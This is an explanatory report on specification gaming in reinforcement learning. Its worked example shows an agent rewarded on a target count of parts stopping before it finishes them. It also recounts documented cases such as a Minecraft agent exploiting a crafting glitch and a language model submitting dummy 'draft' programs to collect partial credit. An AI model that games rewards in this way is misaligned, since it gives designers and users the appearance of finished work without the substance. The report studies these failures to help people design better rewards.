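# Why Agents Rewarded for a Target Number of Parts Stop Before Finishing Them

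## What do reward, stopping and specification gaming mean here?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program acts and receives a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. A human designer usually writes the scoring rule, which can have flaws that are hard to notice. Suppose the rule counts the parts the program has made, whether or not they are complete. Completing them may then add nothing to the score. If the program can also end its own work session, the highest-scoring behaviour may be to start the target number of parts and then stop.

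Researchers classify behaviour like this as "specification gaming". Explaining it takes about a dozen terms, and one building task can illustrate nearly all of them. The task is an invented example and does not describe a system that somebody trained.

### The building task

In this example, a program makes parts from raw stock in a real or simulated workshop. The program is the *agent* and everything it acts on is the *environment*. At each step the agent receives a description, called the *state*, of how many parts are on the bench, how far along each one is, and how much stock remains. It then takes an *action*, which can be to begin a new part, work on a part it began earlier, or stop. A part is *open* once the agent has begun it and *finished* once it meets the designer's standard. The designer wants a set number of finished parts (five, in the worked version of the example).

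After each action, the environment returns a *reward*, which is a single number. Designers choose separately what the agent can observe and what earns it reward, so the state may contain a detailed record of every half-made part while the reward depends on none of it. An agent that leaves parts unfinished may therefore have had information about their condition at every step without that information affecting its reward.

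A *policy* is the agent's rule for acting. For any state, it gives an action or a probability for each available action. Training changes the policy. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a technical overview of the field, Murphy (2024) says the aim is to find the optimal policy, the one with the highest expected sum of rewards. Optimality depends only on the reward the designer wrote down, so an optimal policy can be useless for the job the designer had in mind. In this report, an agent "chooses" to stop when its policy outputs the stop action, which implies nothing about its motives.

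One run of the task, from an empty bench to whatever ends it, is an *episode*. The *return* from a given step is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode, with later rewards scaled down:

$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T-1} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, the sum runs over every step from $t$ until the episode ends at step $T$, and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma$. When $\gamma$ is close to zero, the agent is short-sighted, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, and when $\gamma$ is close to one, future rewards count for nearly as much as present ones. A state's *value* under a policy is the expected return from following that policy from that state onward.

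According to Murphy, the discount factor $\gamma$ serves two purposes. If an interaction could go on forever, a factor below one keeps the return finite, provided the individual rewards are bounded. It also gives more weight to early rewards, which generally pushes the agent to reach its goals sooner. The workshop episode is certain to end, so only the second effect matters there. Murphy also interprets discounting as assuming that the interaction has a probability of $1-\gamma$ of ending at the next step. Under that interpretation, the agent is less likely to receive a reward that takes longer to reach. If the length of the task is fixed and known in advance, the designer can set $\gamma = 1$, which removes discounting.

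### How an episode ends

The length of an episode can depend on the agent's own decisions. Murphy gives the example of a chatbot, where the length of a conversation depends on both what the chatbot does and how the user replies. In the workshop, an episode ends when the agent stops, when a rule ends it because some condition holds, or when time runs out.

Stopping is the only one of the three that the agent chooses. Its policy selects a *stop action* instead of an action that would continue the work. *Premature stopping* means that the agent ends the episode before finishing the task the designer intended, though stopping at that point may still maximize its reward.

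An ending rule is part of the environment's code. For instance, it might end the episode once the number of parts on the bench equals the number ordered. If that rule counts open parts, it will end the episode with work still to do. The result can look just like premature stopping, because the bench holds the right number of parts and some of them are open. But the agent never selected a "stop" action, and it might have continued if the code had let it. The agent's policy still affects the outcome, since an agent that finished each part before beginning the next would leave only the last one open. Even so, the rule is the first thing to repair.

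A time limit can also leave parts unfinished, either because the limit was too short for the work or because the agent was too slow.

Standard software draws these lines a little differently. Gymnasium, a widely used programming interface for reinforcement learning environments, reports the end of an episode with two separate flags, and the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains why. "Terminated" means that the task reached an end state of its own, such as the agent arriving at a goal. "Truncated" means that something outside the task cut the episode short, typically a time limit that the agent cannot observe. Many learning algorithms estimate the value of one state partly from the estimated value of the next. A terminal state has a value of zero, because no reward can follow it. A state that the clock happened to interrupt would have had a future, and the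 algorithm should still count that future. Gymnasium's predecessor used a single "done" signal, and the Farama Foundation found that a large number of implementations treated every "done" as a true ending and so trained their agents on the wrong quantity. (A time limit that belongs to the task itself counts as termination. In that case the agent's state needs to include the time remaining.)

A stop action takes the agent into a terminal state, so it would raise the same "terminated" flag as a rule that ends the episode. Someone reading a training log therefore needs the actions as well as the flags to tell whether the agent quit or a rule cut it off.

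### The proxy and the thing it stands for

In the workshop, the designer's *true objective* is the number of finished parts, and the *proxy reward* is the reward the agent trains on. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a proxy as a signal that stands in for a true objective that is harder to specify directly, such as a sensor reading used in place of a physical state. A part counter fits that description well, because registering that an object is on the bench is easy, while checking that it meets a standard may take an inspection.

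Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising machine behaviour, that proxies are often unavoidable. The true objective can be too sparse, meaning that an untrained agent achieves it so rarely that rewarding it alone gives the algorithm almost nothing to learn from. It can also be impossible to write down precisely. Either problem could arise in the workshop. For example, an agent acting more or less at random might go a very long time without completing a part.

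A *count reward* is any reward computed from how many parts exist, whatever their condition. One kind, a *target count*, is highest when the number of parts equals a set number, so each part beyond that adds nothing or lowers the reward. Another kind, an *open-ended count*, grows with every further item or event. When an agent quits early, a target count is the more likely cause, because only a target count has a point after which more parts don't raise the reward. An open-ended count more often gives the agent a reason to continue.

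### Specification gaming

The usual definition of specification gaming comes from *Specification gaming*, an article by a group at DeepMind (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). It applies the term to behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". An agent that opens the target number of parts and quits meets both conditions, because it reaches the target count without delivering what the designer wanted. An agent that quits after opening one part, when the reward required more, doesn't satisfy even the literal specification. That is a failure to learn, or some other fault, and calling it gaming would mislead the designer about the cause. If the designer only wanted rough blanks for somebody else to complete, opening the target number of parts and quitting isn't gaming either, because it achieves the intended outcome.

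*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) uses a similar two-part test. An action counts as specification gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on the evaluation function. Neither definition refers to what the agent knows or is trying to do, so both suit the workshop, where the agent could be a small table of numbers. For the same reason, calling an action specification gaming is not evidence that the agent was being cunning.

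Krakovna and colleagues blame specification gaming on the misspecified task, and explicitly not on the learning algorithm. For someone developing algorithms, an agent that finds a loophole is a good sign, because the algorithm is meant to find high-reward behaviour. They also warn that a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. Starting parts and quitting is a simple loophole, so finding it probably does not require a strong algorithm. Krakovna and colleagues also concede that unexpected solutions range from unwelcome to brilliant, with no objective way to tell them apart, so somebody has to specify what the task was for.

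They define a task specification broadly, to include the reward function, the choice of training environment, and auxiliary rewards such as *shaping rewards*, which designers add for intermediate progress to speed up learning. In one famous case, shaping rewards led a racing boat to circle for points instead of finishing the course. Under this definition, the workshop's specification includes the ending rule and the decision to give the agent a stop action.

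Dharna and colleagues divide the faults by whether the reward or the environment needs repair. A reward is flawed when the agent's behaviour is valid under the scoring rules but at odds with the underlying goal. A count reward that treats open and finished parts alike has this flaw. In other cases the scoring may be reasonable, but the environment is too loosely constrained, and the agent gets past the challenge through a glitch or an omission. A simulator bug that registers one part as two would be an example. The paper calls the boundary fuzzy because reward and environment specify a task jointly. The workshop shows this overlap, since early stopping there depends on both the reward and the stop action, which belongs to the environment. Deleting the stop action would give an agent on a target count no more reason to finish its parts, and it might well sit idle beside them until time ran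 out. For premature stopping under a target count, the reward is therefore the better place to look first.

Many researchers call specification gaming "reward hacking". Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that people use "reward hacking" narrowly, to mean exploiting a reward during training, and broadly, to mean exploiting any evaluation function, including after training. Within reinforcement learning itself, "specification gaming" and "reward hacking" are close enough to treat as synonyms.

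Goodhart's law, commonly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", underlies all of this. "Target" here means whatever somebody is trying to maximise, not the set number in a target count, so an open-ended count is also a target in Goodhart's sense.

### Two terms that mislead

In machine learning, "early stopping" means halting the training process before it has run its full course. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the term in this sense, which can be confusing here because the paper also deals with proxy rewards. As training increases the proxy reward, the true reward commonly rises at first and then falls, and the paper derives a point at which to stop optimising the policy. The people running the training stop it there as a precaution, which the paper acknowledges can itself lose some true reward. Premature stopping is when the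 agent itself quits early within an episode, and a fully trained agent may do this in every episode.

The other confusing term is "count-based". In reinforcement learning it usually refers to exploration, which means getting an agent to try things whose results are still uncertain. Murphy describes a bonus that is large when the agent has seldom tried a given action in a given state, and that shrinks as the count of the agent's own past visits and attempts grows. A count reward is instead based on the number of objects in the workshop. An agent could train with both at once, but the exploration bonus would not measure how many parts were on the bench.

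## How does a target count make an agent stop with its parts unfinished?

Under a target count, an agent does best by leaving its parts unfinished if finishing them adds nothing to the reward and has a drawback, usually a delay before the reward arrives or a chance of losing it. A small constructed example is enough to show this. The example is constructed since none of the 26 accounts that Dharna and colleagues collected, and no entry in a 2024 copy of the public list *Specification Gaming Examples*, describes an agent that stopped because its count matched a target. Published systems that build game levels, floor plans and molecules do contain the example's individual elements, including target counts and stop actions.

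### Five parts, twenty actions

The designer wants five finished parts. Opening a part takes one action and finishing it takes three more, so the agent needs 5 actions to open all five parts and 20 to open and finish them. When the agent stops, it receives a reward of 1 if exactly five parts are on the bench, open or finished, and 0 otherwise. No other action brings a reward or penalty. The discount factor is 0.99, so each action the agent takes before stopping shrinks the reward by 1%.

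An agent that opens five parts and then stops gets a return of

$$0.99^5 = 0.951$$

and an agent that finishes all five before stopping gets

$$0.99^{20} = 0.818$$

On the true objective, quitting early scores 0 and finishing scores 5.

Opening five parts and then stopping is an optimal policy, as working backwards from a full bench shows. With five parts there, stopping gives a reward of 1, and doing anything else first gives at most 0.99. With four parts, stopping gives 0, while opening one more leads to a full bench a step later, so the position is worth 0.99. The same reasoning gives 0.98 for three parts, and so on down to 0.951 for an empty bench. A step spent finishing a part delays the reward without changing the count, so an optimal policy never includes one.

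The discount factor changes the gap between the two returns but not which one is larger. At a discount factor of 0.999, quitting early returns 0.995 and finishing returns 0.980. At 0.9, the returns are 0.590 and 0.122. The shortcut is probably easier to learn at 0.9, because a difference that large stands out from the variation between episodes.

### What happens without discounting

A designer who knows that every episode will end might set the discount factor to 1. Both policies then earn a return of exactly 1, as does any other policy that stops with five parts on the bench, so the reward neither favours nor penalises finishing the parts.

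Even when the two policies earn the same reward, the agent isn't equally likely to learn them. An untrained agent might pick at random, with equal probability, between opening a part, working on one and stopping. It would stop after opening exactly five parts in one episode out of 64. Of those episodes, at most about one in 6,000 would include the fifteen steps needed to finish all five. So nearly all the behaviour rewarded early in training leaves parts unfinished, and nothing in the reward pushes the agent away from it. Which policy it finally learns depends on details such as how the algorithm explores and breaks ties, which the designer probably chose for other reasons.

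Designers sometimes add a small penalty for each working action to discourage dawdling, which also breaks the tie in favor of quitting early. If every action except stopping carries a penalty of $c$, quitting early returns $1 - 5c$ and finishing returns $1 - 20c$. With a penalty of 0.01, those returns are 0.95 and 0.80. If the penalty is above 0.2, the total for opening five parts exceeds the reward, and the agent does best by stopping before it opens any. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, includes a simple version of this effect, where ending the episode early is the right policy if every step earns −1 and the wrong one if every step earns +1.

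### When finishing can spoil the count

Now suppose there is no discounting and no charge, but finishing is delicate work. Each of the fifteen finishing steps has a 2% chance of ruining the part, which then comes off the bench, and there is no spare stock to replace it. The count survives all fifteen steps with probability

$$0.98^{15} = 0.74$$

so finishing everything has an expected return of 0.74. Stopping as soon as five parts are open returns 1 for certain.

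The table gives the return for each number of parts the agent might finish before stopping. One column applies only the discount and the other only the risk.

| Parts finished before stopping | Actions before stopping | Return with discount factor 0.99, no risk | Expected return with 2% risk, no discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.951 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.923 | 0.941 |
| 2 | 11 | 0.895 | 0.886 |
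| 3 | 14 | 0.869 | 0.834 |
| 4 | 17 | 0.843 | 0.785 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.818 | 0.739 |

In both columns, the return falls with every part the agent finishes, the reverse of what the designer wants. With both the discount and the risk, the return is about 0.60 for finishing every part, compared with 0.951 for quitting early.

The designer would accept the same risk. A single part survives its three finishing steps with probability 0.94, so an agent that worked on all five parts, continuing after any breakage, would deliver 4.7 finished parts on average. The designer would lose about 6% of the parts, but the agent would lose about a quarter of its expected reward, because the reward is all or nothing and ruining one part forfeits as much as ruining five. Four finished parts earn 0 and five untouched blanks earn 1, although the designer prefers the four finished parts. *Defining and Characterizing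 Reward Hacking* (2022) uses this kind of strict reversal to define a hackable proxy.

This result depends on the damage being permanent. If spare stock were unlimited, the agent could open a replacement for any ruined part. Without discounting, it would lose nothing by doing so, and the two policies would tie again.

The risk can also come from the agent's own policy, because an agent in training usually explores by taking some actions at random. If 2% of its steps open a sixth part by accident, and it can't remove one, the chance of getting through fifteen finishing steps with exactly five parts is again 0.74. An agent that finishes each part before opening the next faces this risk only on the last three steps, when five parts are already on the bench. Before then, opening a part too early does no harm. Stopping as soon as the count matches avoids the risk, so an agent may have a reason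 to quit early during training even in a workshop where nothing breaks.

### The general rule for stopping

The discount, the charge and the risk all enter through one comparison. An agent that maximises its return should stop when the reward available now is at least the best expected return from continuing:

$$r_{\text{stop}}(s) \;\ge\; \max_{a \neq \text{stop}} \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma V^*(s') \,\big]$$

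The left side is the reward for stopping in state $s$. The right side is the immediate reward for the best action $a$ other than stopping, plus the discounted value of the next state, $s'$, if the agent acts optimally from there on.

*Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to deciding how many tools to give a language-model agent before it begins a task. Each tool, such as a search engine or database, has a cost. The method goes down a ranked list of tools and compares the payoff from stopping at the current one with the best payoff from any longer selection. Stopping is optimal exactly when no longer selection has a higher payoff. The paper calls the difference between the two payoffs the decision gap, and its size is the payoff that a wrong choice would lose.

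In the workshop, with five open parts on the bench, that gap is small. Under the 0.99 discount factor, taking one finishing step and then stopping returns 0.99, only 0.01 less than stopping at once. Under the 2% risk, the difference is 0.02. The differences in the table are larger because finishing the set takes fifteen steps, and each is a slightly worse choice than stopping. A partly trained agent could easily take a few finishing steps before it stops, so the target count could still be the cause even if one or two parts on the bench are finished.

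When stopping and continuing have equal payoffs, Feng and colleagues choose stopping. This is harmless in their setting because the payoff measures everything they care about. In the workshop, the reward is only a proxy for what the designer wants. An agent built to break ties the same way would lose no reward by stopping at five open parts. It would therefore stop there every time, even with no discounting, charge or risk, and leave the designer with no finished parts.

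The rule also requires the agent to look more than one step ahead. From an empty bench, opening one part and then stopping earns 0, the same as stopping immediately, so an agent that compared only those two options would have no reason to begin. It has to consider the reward for continuing all the way to five parts. Under the main payoff that Feng and colleagues study, a set of tools likewise has no task value if it lacks even one necessary tool. A workshop agent that stops with two open parts may not have learned that opening three more would earn a reward, and changing how the reward treats unfinished parts wouldn't necessarily fix that.

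The agent will continue at five open parts only if something raises the right-hand side of the inequality above 1. A bonus for finished parts would do this if it outweighed the delay and the risk. Recording the condition of each part in the state would not change either side.

### When the agent receives the reward

So far the agent has received its reward only on stopping. Several published level generators, which are agents that build maps for games, pay along the way instead. In *Learning Controllable Content Generators* (2021), the target may be a certain number of separate regions, and each edit earns the amount by which it has brought the map closer to the target:

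$$r_t = l_{t-1} - l_t$$

Here $l_t$ is the distance from the target after step $t$. *Learning Controllable 3D Level Generators* (2022) uses the same formula for a dungeon whose targets include one chest and between two and five enemies. *Human-Aligned Procedural Level Generation Reinforcement Learning via Text-Level-Sketch Shared Representation* (2025) rewards an agent this way for approaching a desired number of bats.

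In the workshop, the distance runs from 1 for an empty bench to 0 for five parts, so this formula gives a reward of 0.2 for opening each of the five parts. Without discounting, the intermediate distances cancel when the rewards are added up, and the total is the starting distance minus the final one. Once five parts are on the bench, the agent has received all the reward it can get.

With this change, the agent still has a reason to open all five parts quickly, but the discount no longer rules out finishing them, as it did in the original example. Finishing them afterwards doesn't delay the reward, which has already arrived. With a discount factor of 0.99, the return is 0.980 whether the agent stops at five open parts or goes on to finish them all.

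The 2% risk would still give the agent a reason to stop. Each ruined part lowers the reward by 0.2, so working through the whole bench loses about 0.06 on average, while stopping loses nothing. The loss is smaller than before because the reward falls gradually instead of dropping from 1 to 0.

Other reward schemes based on the same count lead to quite different behaviour. Suppose the agent receives a penalty equal to its distance from the target after every working action, and stopping ends the penalties. Without discounting, the penalties for opening five parts total 2, while stopping at once brings none, so the agent should stop with an empty bench. *Learning Controllable 3D Level Generators* avoids using the distance itself as the reward for a related reason: such a reward would never be positive, which could lead to more conservative behaviour. Now suppose the agent receives a reward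 of 1 for every step on which the bench holds exactly five parts. It should then open five and never stop, and finishing them makes no difference to its return. To predict premature stopping, a designer therefore needs to know when the reward arrives and whether stopping gives up any later reward, as well as the target count.

The level generators in *Learning Controllable Content Generators* also differ from the workshop in having no stop action. An episode ends when the map reaches its target, when the agent has made as many changes as there are tiles on the map, or when it runs out of steps. If the workshop episode similarly ended when the agent opened its fifth part, and the agent received the reward at that moment, it could finish at most four parts. With a discount factor of 0.99, opening five in a row would return 0.961, and finishing four before opening the last would return 0.851,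 so discounting would still make it better to leave the parts unfinished.

Agents that design molecules choose from actions more like the workshop agent's. *Pretraining Generative Flow Networks with Inexpensive Rewards for Molecular Graph Generation* (2025) gives its agent five types of action: add an atom, add a bond, set an atom's properties, set a bond's properties, or stop. The agent can therefore add an atom and stop before setting its properties. The system blocks chemically invalid actions, so every intermediate state is a valid molecule, though not necessarily the intended one. *Graph Convolutional Policy Network for Goal-Directed Molecular Graph Generation* (2018) gives its agent a final reward when it chooses to stop, as in the workshop, and small rewards along the way for obeying the rules of chemistry. Whether stopping early increases the agent's reward in a system like this depends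 on what the final reward measures.

### Counting open parts as finished

The workshop reward has three faults, and a designer could fix one without fixing the others. In the five-part example, the fault that matters most is that an unfinished part counts as much as a finished one.

Suppose the designer changes only the reward condition, so that the agent receives 1 for stopping with exactly five finished parts. Opening five parts and stopping without finishing them then returns 0. Finishing all five returns 0.818 with the discount, or 0.74 with the risk, so the agent does better by finishing them. The discount still favors speed, but the quickest way to get the reward is now to finish all five parts.

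Real systems may need several conditions to define a finished part. *JARVIS* (2026), a project on robotic assembly, counts a brick as completed only if it has moved more than 5 millimetres from where it began, lies within 5 centimetres of its target, and is not in the robot's gripper when the episode ends. Each condition excludes something that a simple count would accept. Without the gripper condition, for example, a robot could get credit for holding a brick near its target without ever putting it down. The 5-centimetre allowance is generous, and a separate score measures how accurately each brick is placed.

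*Reinforced Molecular Optimization with Neighborhood-Controlled Grammars* (2020) deals with unfinished work more directly. Its agent builds a molecule by replacing placeholder nodes one at a time. The agent is rewarded for the molecule's properties only if no placeholders remain when generation ends. Otherwise, it receives a fixed reward of zero or less. A placeholder is very similar to an open part, and even one left over makes the whole molecule count as incomplete.

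In Minecraft, an agent earned rewards for items that only looked finished. Dharna and colleagues recount that OpenAI researchers rewarded the agent for obtaining items. If it clicked on an item in the recipe book and closed the inventory at the right moment, the item appeared in the inventory even though the agent had not crafted it. The agent could not use the item but still collected the reward, and it learned to do this repeatedly. The reward was not based on a target count, and the agent did not end the episode.

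The Minecraft agent also needed a real crafting table, not a phantom one, to make better tools and earn further rewards. Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent that has learned to reach those later rewards often enough will abandon the trick, because it lowers the overall score. In the workshop, nothing the agent does later depends on a part being finished, so more experience would not give it the same reason to change.

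### Ignoring how the parts fit together

Suppose the five parts are the four legs and the seat of a stool. An agent rewarded only for the number of finished parts would earn the full reward for five loose pieces, even if all five were legs. It could finish every part properly and stop before assembling anything, and better inspection of the individual parts would not prevent this. Stopping there is fine if the order was for five loose parts.

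*Rollback-Free Stable Brick Structures Generation* (2026) addresses this problem in a system that generates brick models to match a given shape. One of its rewards measures how well the space filled by the bricks matches that shape. A brick model can fill the right space and still be a set of vertical stacks with nothing holding them together. The training therefore also rewards interlocking, measured as the share of bricks above the ground layer that bridge the bricks below them. It also rewards structures that form one connected piece.

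Floor plans raise the same issue, since a plan can have the right number of rooms even if they overlap or have no doors between them. In *Generative Floor Plan Design with LLMs via Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Lara, Milios and colleagues (2026) give zero reward to any plan with overlapping rooms. Valid plans without overlaps earn the average of two scores, one for how well the connections between rooms match the request and one for how close the total floor area is to the requested total. The share of eight-room plans with an overlap fell from 37% before reinforcement learning to 13% after it.

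The area score has a weakness similar to that of a count, because the total area can be right when the sizes of individual rooms are wrong. After reinforcement learning, the average error in room size rose slightly, from 8% to 10% for eight-room plans, and it also rose at the other three plan sizes. These changes are small compared with the variation between plans, and Lara and colleagues describe the results before and after as similar. At most, the figures are weak evidence that individual room sizes can become less accurate when the reward depends only on their total.

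In *Design Process is a Reinforcement Learning Problem*, Kakooee and Dillunberger (2022) have an agent divide a floor plan by placing a fixed number of walls, and the episode ends once all of them are in place. The environment checks each room as the agent creates it. If the room fails its area or proportion test, the environment removes the wall, gives the agent a penalty of 1, and lets it try again. The agent therefore can't reach the required number of walls unless every room has passed its tests. The final reward is lower for each pair of rooms that were requested to be next to each other but aren't.

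*PCGRL* (Khalifa, Bontrager and colleagues, 2020) combines exact counts with conditions on arrangement when training agents to design game levels. In a simplified version of *The Legend of Zelda*, a level needs exactly one player, one key and one door, and the player must be able to reach the key and then the door along a path of at least 16 steps. The paper suggests in passing that a house-layout generator could end after creating a certain number of rooms. A count alone would accept rooms that nobody could enter.

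Khalifa and colleagues trained agents to build levels for the puzzle game *Sokoban* that take at least 18 steps to solve. With no limit on how much of the map they could change, the agents produced solvable levels 67.5% to 88.3% of the time, depending on how they moved around the map, but most of the levels were too easy. The researchers suspect that the agents needed longer training and a stronger automatic solver. Because the goal included difficulty, the shortfall was a failure to learn, not specification gaming. A reward that checked only for one player and equal numbers of crates and targets could have counted the same levels as complete successes.

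### Making further work a threat to the count

Once the count matches the target, any further change leaves the reward the same or lowers it. In a simple *Pac-Man* example from Khalifa and colleagues, adding a player to a level earns a positive reward if the level has none and a negative reward otherwise.

The workshop reward reaches its maximum after 5 actions, but the job takes 20. The remaining 15 actions can lower the reward but not raise it. Having a maximum is not itself the problem, since a reward for five finished parts has one too, and an agent that reaches it should stop. Removing the maximum from the workshop reward would give the agent a reason to keep opening parts until the stock ran out, but still no reason to finish them.

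A milder version of the fault can remain even when only finished parts count. Suppose five parts all meet the designer's standard, one of them barely, and another hour of work might improve that part or ruin it. The designer may think the attempt worthwhile, but the agent's reward could fall and can't rise, so the agent should leave the part alone. Whether this matters depends on how much the designer cares about quality beyond the minimum.

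Changing "exactly five" to "at least five" removes the penalty for opening a sixth part by accident. It also lets the agent open spares in case some parts break, if there is enough stock. Restoring a part whenever a finishing step goes wrong, much as Kakooee and Dillunberger undo a bad wall, would deal with breakages more completely, but a penalty like theirs for the failed attempt would still discourage the agent from trying. As long as open parts count in full, either change can at best make finishing and stopping equally rewarding, and the discount or a penalty for each action would then make stopping the better choice.

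## Why do designers reward counts, and why do they miss the fault?

Designers reward counts because a count is easy to compute, needs no judgement of quality, and starts to rise long before the whole task is done. The fault is easy to miss because in nearly every example the designer has seen, whoever made five parts also finished them.

### Cheap signals of progress

*Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) trains a language model to write programs that build other machine-learning models. The obvious reward is the resulting model's performance on test data, but a program gets that reward only if it completes every stage, from loading the data to making predictions. The researchers therefore have a second copy of the language model insert print statements into the program, then search the output for the expected messages. A program that fails completely scores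 −10, and each message found adds 0.1. The search takes very little compute, but a match shows only that the program got past a stage such as data loading, not that it loaded the data sensibly.

*SecureCodeRL* (2026) shows how a designer arrives at such a reward. Many of the programs in that project printed nothing, and others crashed. The reward gives a total of 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 if the program also runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints anything. The last 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. Each stage responds to a failure the designer had observed, but a program that prints one arbitrary word gets 60% of the full reward.

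### When the true reward teaches nothing

Dharna and colleagues give the best defence of these proxies, which is that the true objective may be too sparse to learn from. In the five-part example, an agent acting at random would earn the count reward in one episode out of 64, but would earn a reward for finished parts in at most about one out of 400,000.

Language models have the same difficulty. A common training method has the model attempt each task several times, then reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt scores zero, none is above average, and the model learns nothing from that task. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this happening to a 14-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs. The engineers stabilised the training run, but only about 5% of attempts passed any test, and the model gained no new ability to fix bugs.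 *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that a plain success-or-failure reward was enough for mazes, which the model could already solve fairly often. The same reward gave little useful signal on the puzzles FlowFree and Sokoban, which the model almost never solved at first.

Rewarding intermediate progress also helped in robotics. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), agents rewarded only for success had a success rate of 0.17 across 12 simulated tabletop tasks. With hand-written rewards for intermediate progress, the rate was 0.74.

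The defence doesn't hold for every task, though. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, trained agents on small grid puzzles. In one, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Rewarding only the goal gave 2.3% success, and hand-written bonuses gave 100%. But in a puzzle that only required finding a way through four rooms, success was 27.2% with the goal reward alone and 17.7% with the bonuses. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) likewise found that a denser reward can lower the success rate. It also found that current methods cannot discover necessary subgoals that carry no reward, which is a point in favour of rewarding them.

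A designer can also change the tasks instead of the reward. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a small language model to find a path through a graph with ten branches, each ten steps long. The model never found one, so it never received a reward. Three methods meant for scarce rewards also failed. Prakash and Buvanesh then mixed in an equal number of easier graphs, with five branches of five steps each. They still rewarded only correct answers, and the model learned the harder task too.

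This result is weaker evidence against counts than it may look. Two of the failed methods judge an intermediate step by whether later attempts from that point succeed, so without any successes they had no signal. A count of open parts would still provide one. However, one of the two methods failed even when Prakash and Buvanesh gave it a signal by supplying a helper model that could solve the task. The result does show that a proxy isn't the only way past a reward of zero. Mixing in easier tasks can also work, which in the workshop would mean adding orders for a single part. But the choice of easier tasks matters. When the easy graphs had only two branches, the model often checked two branches of a hard graph and then gave its answer.

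### Partial credit with a cap

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, use a count in a way that takes early stopping into account. They train language-model agents to handle customer-service requests with software tools that often fail. The agent may need to retry a tool, switch to another, or hand the request over when no route is left. The reward for an episode $\tau$ is

$$R(\tau) = \begin{cases} \text{eff}(\tau)\cdot \text{rep}(\tau) & \text{if the agent completes the task} \\[4pt] 0.3\cdot\dfrac{\text{matched actions}}{\text{total required}}\cdot \text{rep}(\tau) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

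The fraction is the share of the task's required actions that the agent has taken. The efficiency factor, eff, is 1 for episodes of up to 12 turns, then falls by 0.02 for each further turn to a minimum of 0.3. The repetition factor, rep, is normally 1, but drops to 0.5 if the agent makes the same call three times and to 0 if it makes the call four times.

Without the partial credit, all attempts at the same task earned the same reward in 38% of the training tasks, so the agent could learn nothing from comparing those attempts.

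Like a target count, the partial credit has a maximum, which the agent reaches once it has taken all the required actions. The cap of 0.3 is the main protection against stopping there. Training limits an episode to 25 steps, and if these are the turns that the efficiency factor counts, a completed task with no repeated calls scores at least 0.74. A similar reward in the workshop might give 0.3 for stopping with five open parts and 1 for stopping with five finished ones. With a discount factor of 0.99, quitting early would return 0.285 and finishing would return 0.818, so the agent would do better to finish.

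The other protection is that Chen and colleagues don't reward giving up, even though some of their training tasks are impossible and the right response to those is to hand the request over. They left this reward out because it "could incentivize premature stopping". Without it, an agent that quits a solvable task misses the completion reward and gets nothing in return.

The repetition factor, by contrast, makes stopping more attractive. Suppose the agent has taken 80% of the required actions, has already made one call twice, and can only stop or try that call again. Stopping earns 0.24. A third identical call halves whatever the agent earns afterwards, so trying again is worthwhile only if it has more than about a 32% chance of completing the task. This penalty may still be sensible, because it discourages endless retries.

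All of this follows from the formula. The experiments are weaker evidence, because the paper's comparison of training methods doesn't isolate the effect of partial credit. Handovers rose from 23.7% of episodes to 33.3% after impossible tasks were added to the training, but Chen and colleagues caution that this figure doesn't measure whether the agent was right to give up.

A low cap is not always enough. *Agnostics* (2025) reports an experiment in which a language model learned to write Lua programs. A program that passed every test earned 1, and one that ran without errors but gave a wrong answer earned 0.2. During training, the partial reward rose faster than the full one. The model often announced a "draft" and submitted a program that ignored the problem, such as one that only printed a zero.

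The cap here was lower than Chen and colleagues' 0.3, and the model exploited it anyway. A likely reason is that a serious attempt put the partial credit at risk. A dummy program earns 0.2 for certain, while a real attempt may crash and earn nothing. If $p$ is the chance that the real attempt passes and $c$ the chance that it crashes, its expected reward is

$$p + 0.2\,(1-p-c) = 0.2 + 0.8p - 0.2c$$

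so the dummy program does better whenever $p$ is less than a quarter of $c$. On problems that the model could rarely solve, that condition would be easy to meet. The customer-service agent, by contrast, can usually keep its credit for earlier actions while it tries to finish, as long as it avoids repeating itself. A designer who adds partial credit should therefore check what the agent stands to lose by continuing, as well as the size of the cap.

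### Why the count looks right beforehand

Suppose the designer tests the workshop reward on records of a skilled worker who always finishes one part before beginning the next. Whenever the worker stops for the day, the number of parts on the bench equals the number of finished parts. The count therefore matches the true objective throughout these records, and more records like them would not reveal the fault.

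*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human behaviour. The definition allows the two to differ by any amount in situations that the base policy rarely or never reaches. The skilled worker rarely or never has five open parts on the bench and no finished ones, but for an agent training on the count, this is the quickest way to the reward.

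*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) makes a related point. Designers think of particular training scenarios and make sure that the reward leads to the right behaviour in those. The agent later meets a scenario nobody thought of, such as a new type of terrain. In the workshop, the agent's own behaviour creates the unfamiliar situation, even if the surroundings stay the same. Testing the reward in ten different workshops wouldn't help much if the same careful worker did the work in all of them.

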